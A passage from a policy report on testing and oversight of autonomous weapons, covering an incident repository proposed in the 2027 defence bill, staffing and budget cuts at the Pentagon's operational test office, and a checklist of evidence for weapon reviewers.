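The sheared pins in other guns are good physical evidence for the board's finding. Young's point about the end-stops is compatible with that finding, since a pin could have broken and a missing end-stop could then have let the gun swing toward the crews beside it. The manufacturer's alleged warning is weaker evidence because Young heard about it second-hand.

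An end-stop works without a message, software or an attentive operator. This makes it valuable, but also easy to leave off after a repair. The equivalent in a loitering munition might be a switch that cuts power to the fuze when the assignment expires. Maintenance crews should test this switch on every munition they have opened and on a sample from the factory.

### Incident reports and the Pentagon's testing office

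South Africa could have inspected its guns if it had known about the earlier failure abroad. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would create an incident repository for American autonomous weapons, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses matters for withdrawal because most failed recalls will do no damage. Without a repository, nobody outside the unit would hear about a munition that took 90 seconds to respond to a recall order but happened to find no radar in that time.

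The repository is not yet law. The December 8 text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on a "test and evaluation repository". The section appears to concern test data, which would not replace reports from units in the field.

The office that would check these weapons has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons independently of the services that buy them. He argued the office did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

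The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes on its oversight list from 265 to 173, according to an August letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff said they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February, only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route were on the office's oversight list.

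The Department of War's budget request, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), would cut funding for operational testing from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027. Congress does not have to agree, and it kept the 2026 budget close to the previous year's $348.7 million despite Hegseth's order. The Senate's spending bill was still a committee draft in mid-November.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By July 31 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, as Senator Warren's office noted. The December House text includes a section on the availability of those reports.

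Demand for testing is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command, meant to build uncrewed forces quickly, to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The directive leaves it to the testing office to order some retesting, so a staff shortage there could mean that nobody orders the tests an update needs.

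### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The pass marks and planned number of tests, with proof that someone fixed both before testing began.
- Successes and failures for each mode, range and type of jamming.
- Tracking data showing where each munition flew after a recall.
- The red team's report, including the attacks that worked.
- Every software change and repair since the last full series of tests, and the tests that followed each one.
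- Recordings of unannounced crew tests late in a shift, including those the crew failed.
- Reports of incidents and near misses, including any from other countries that use the weapon.
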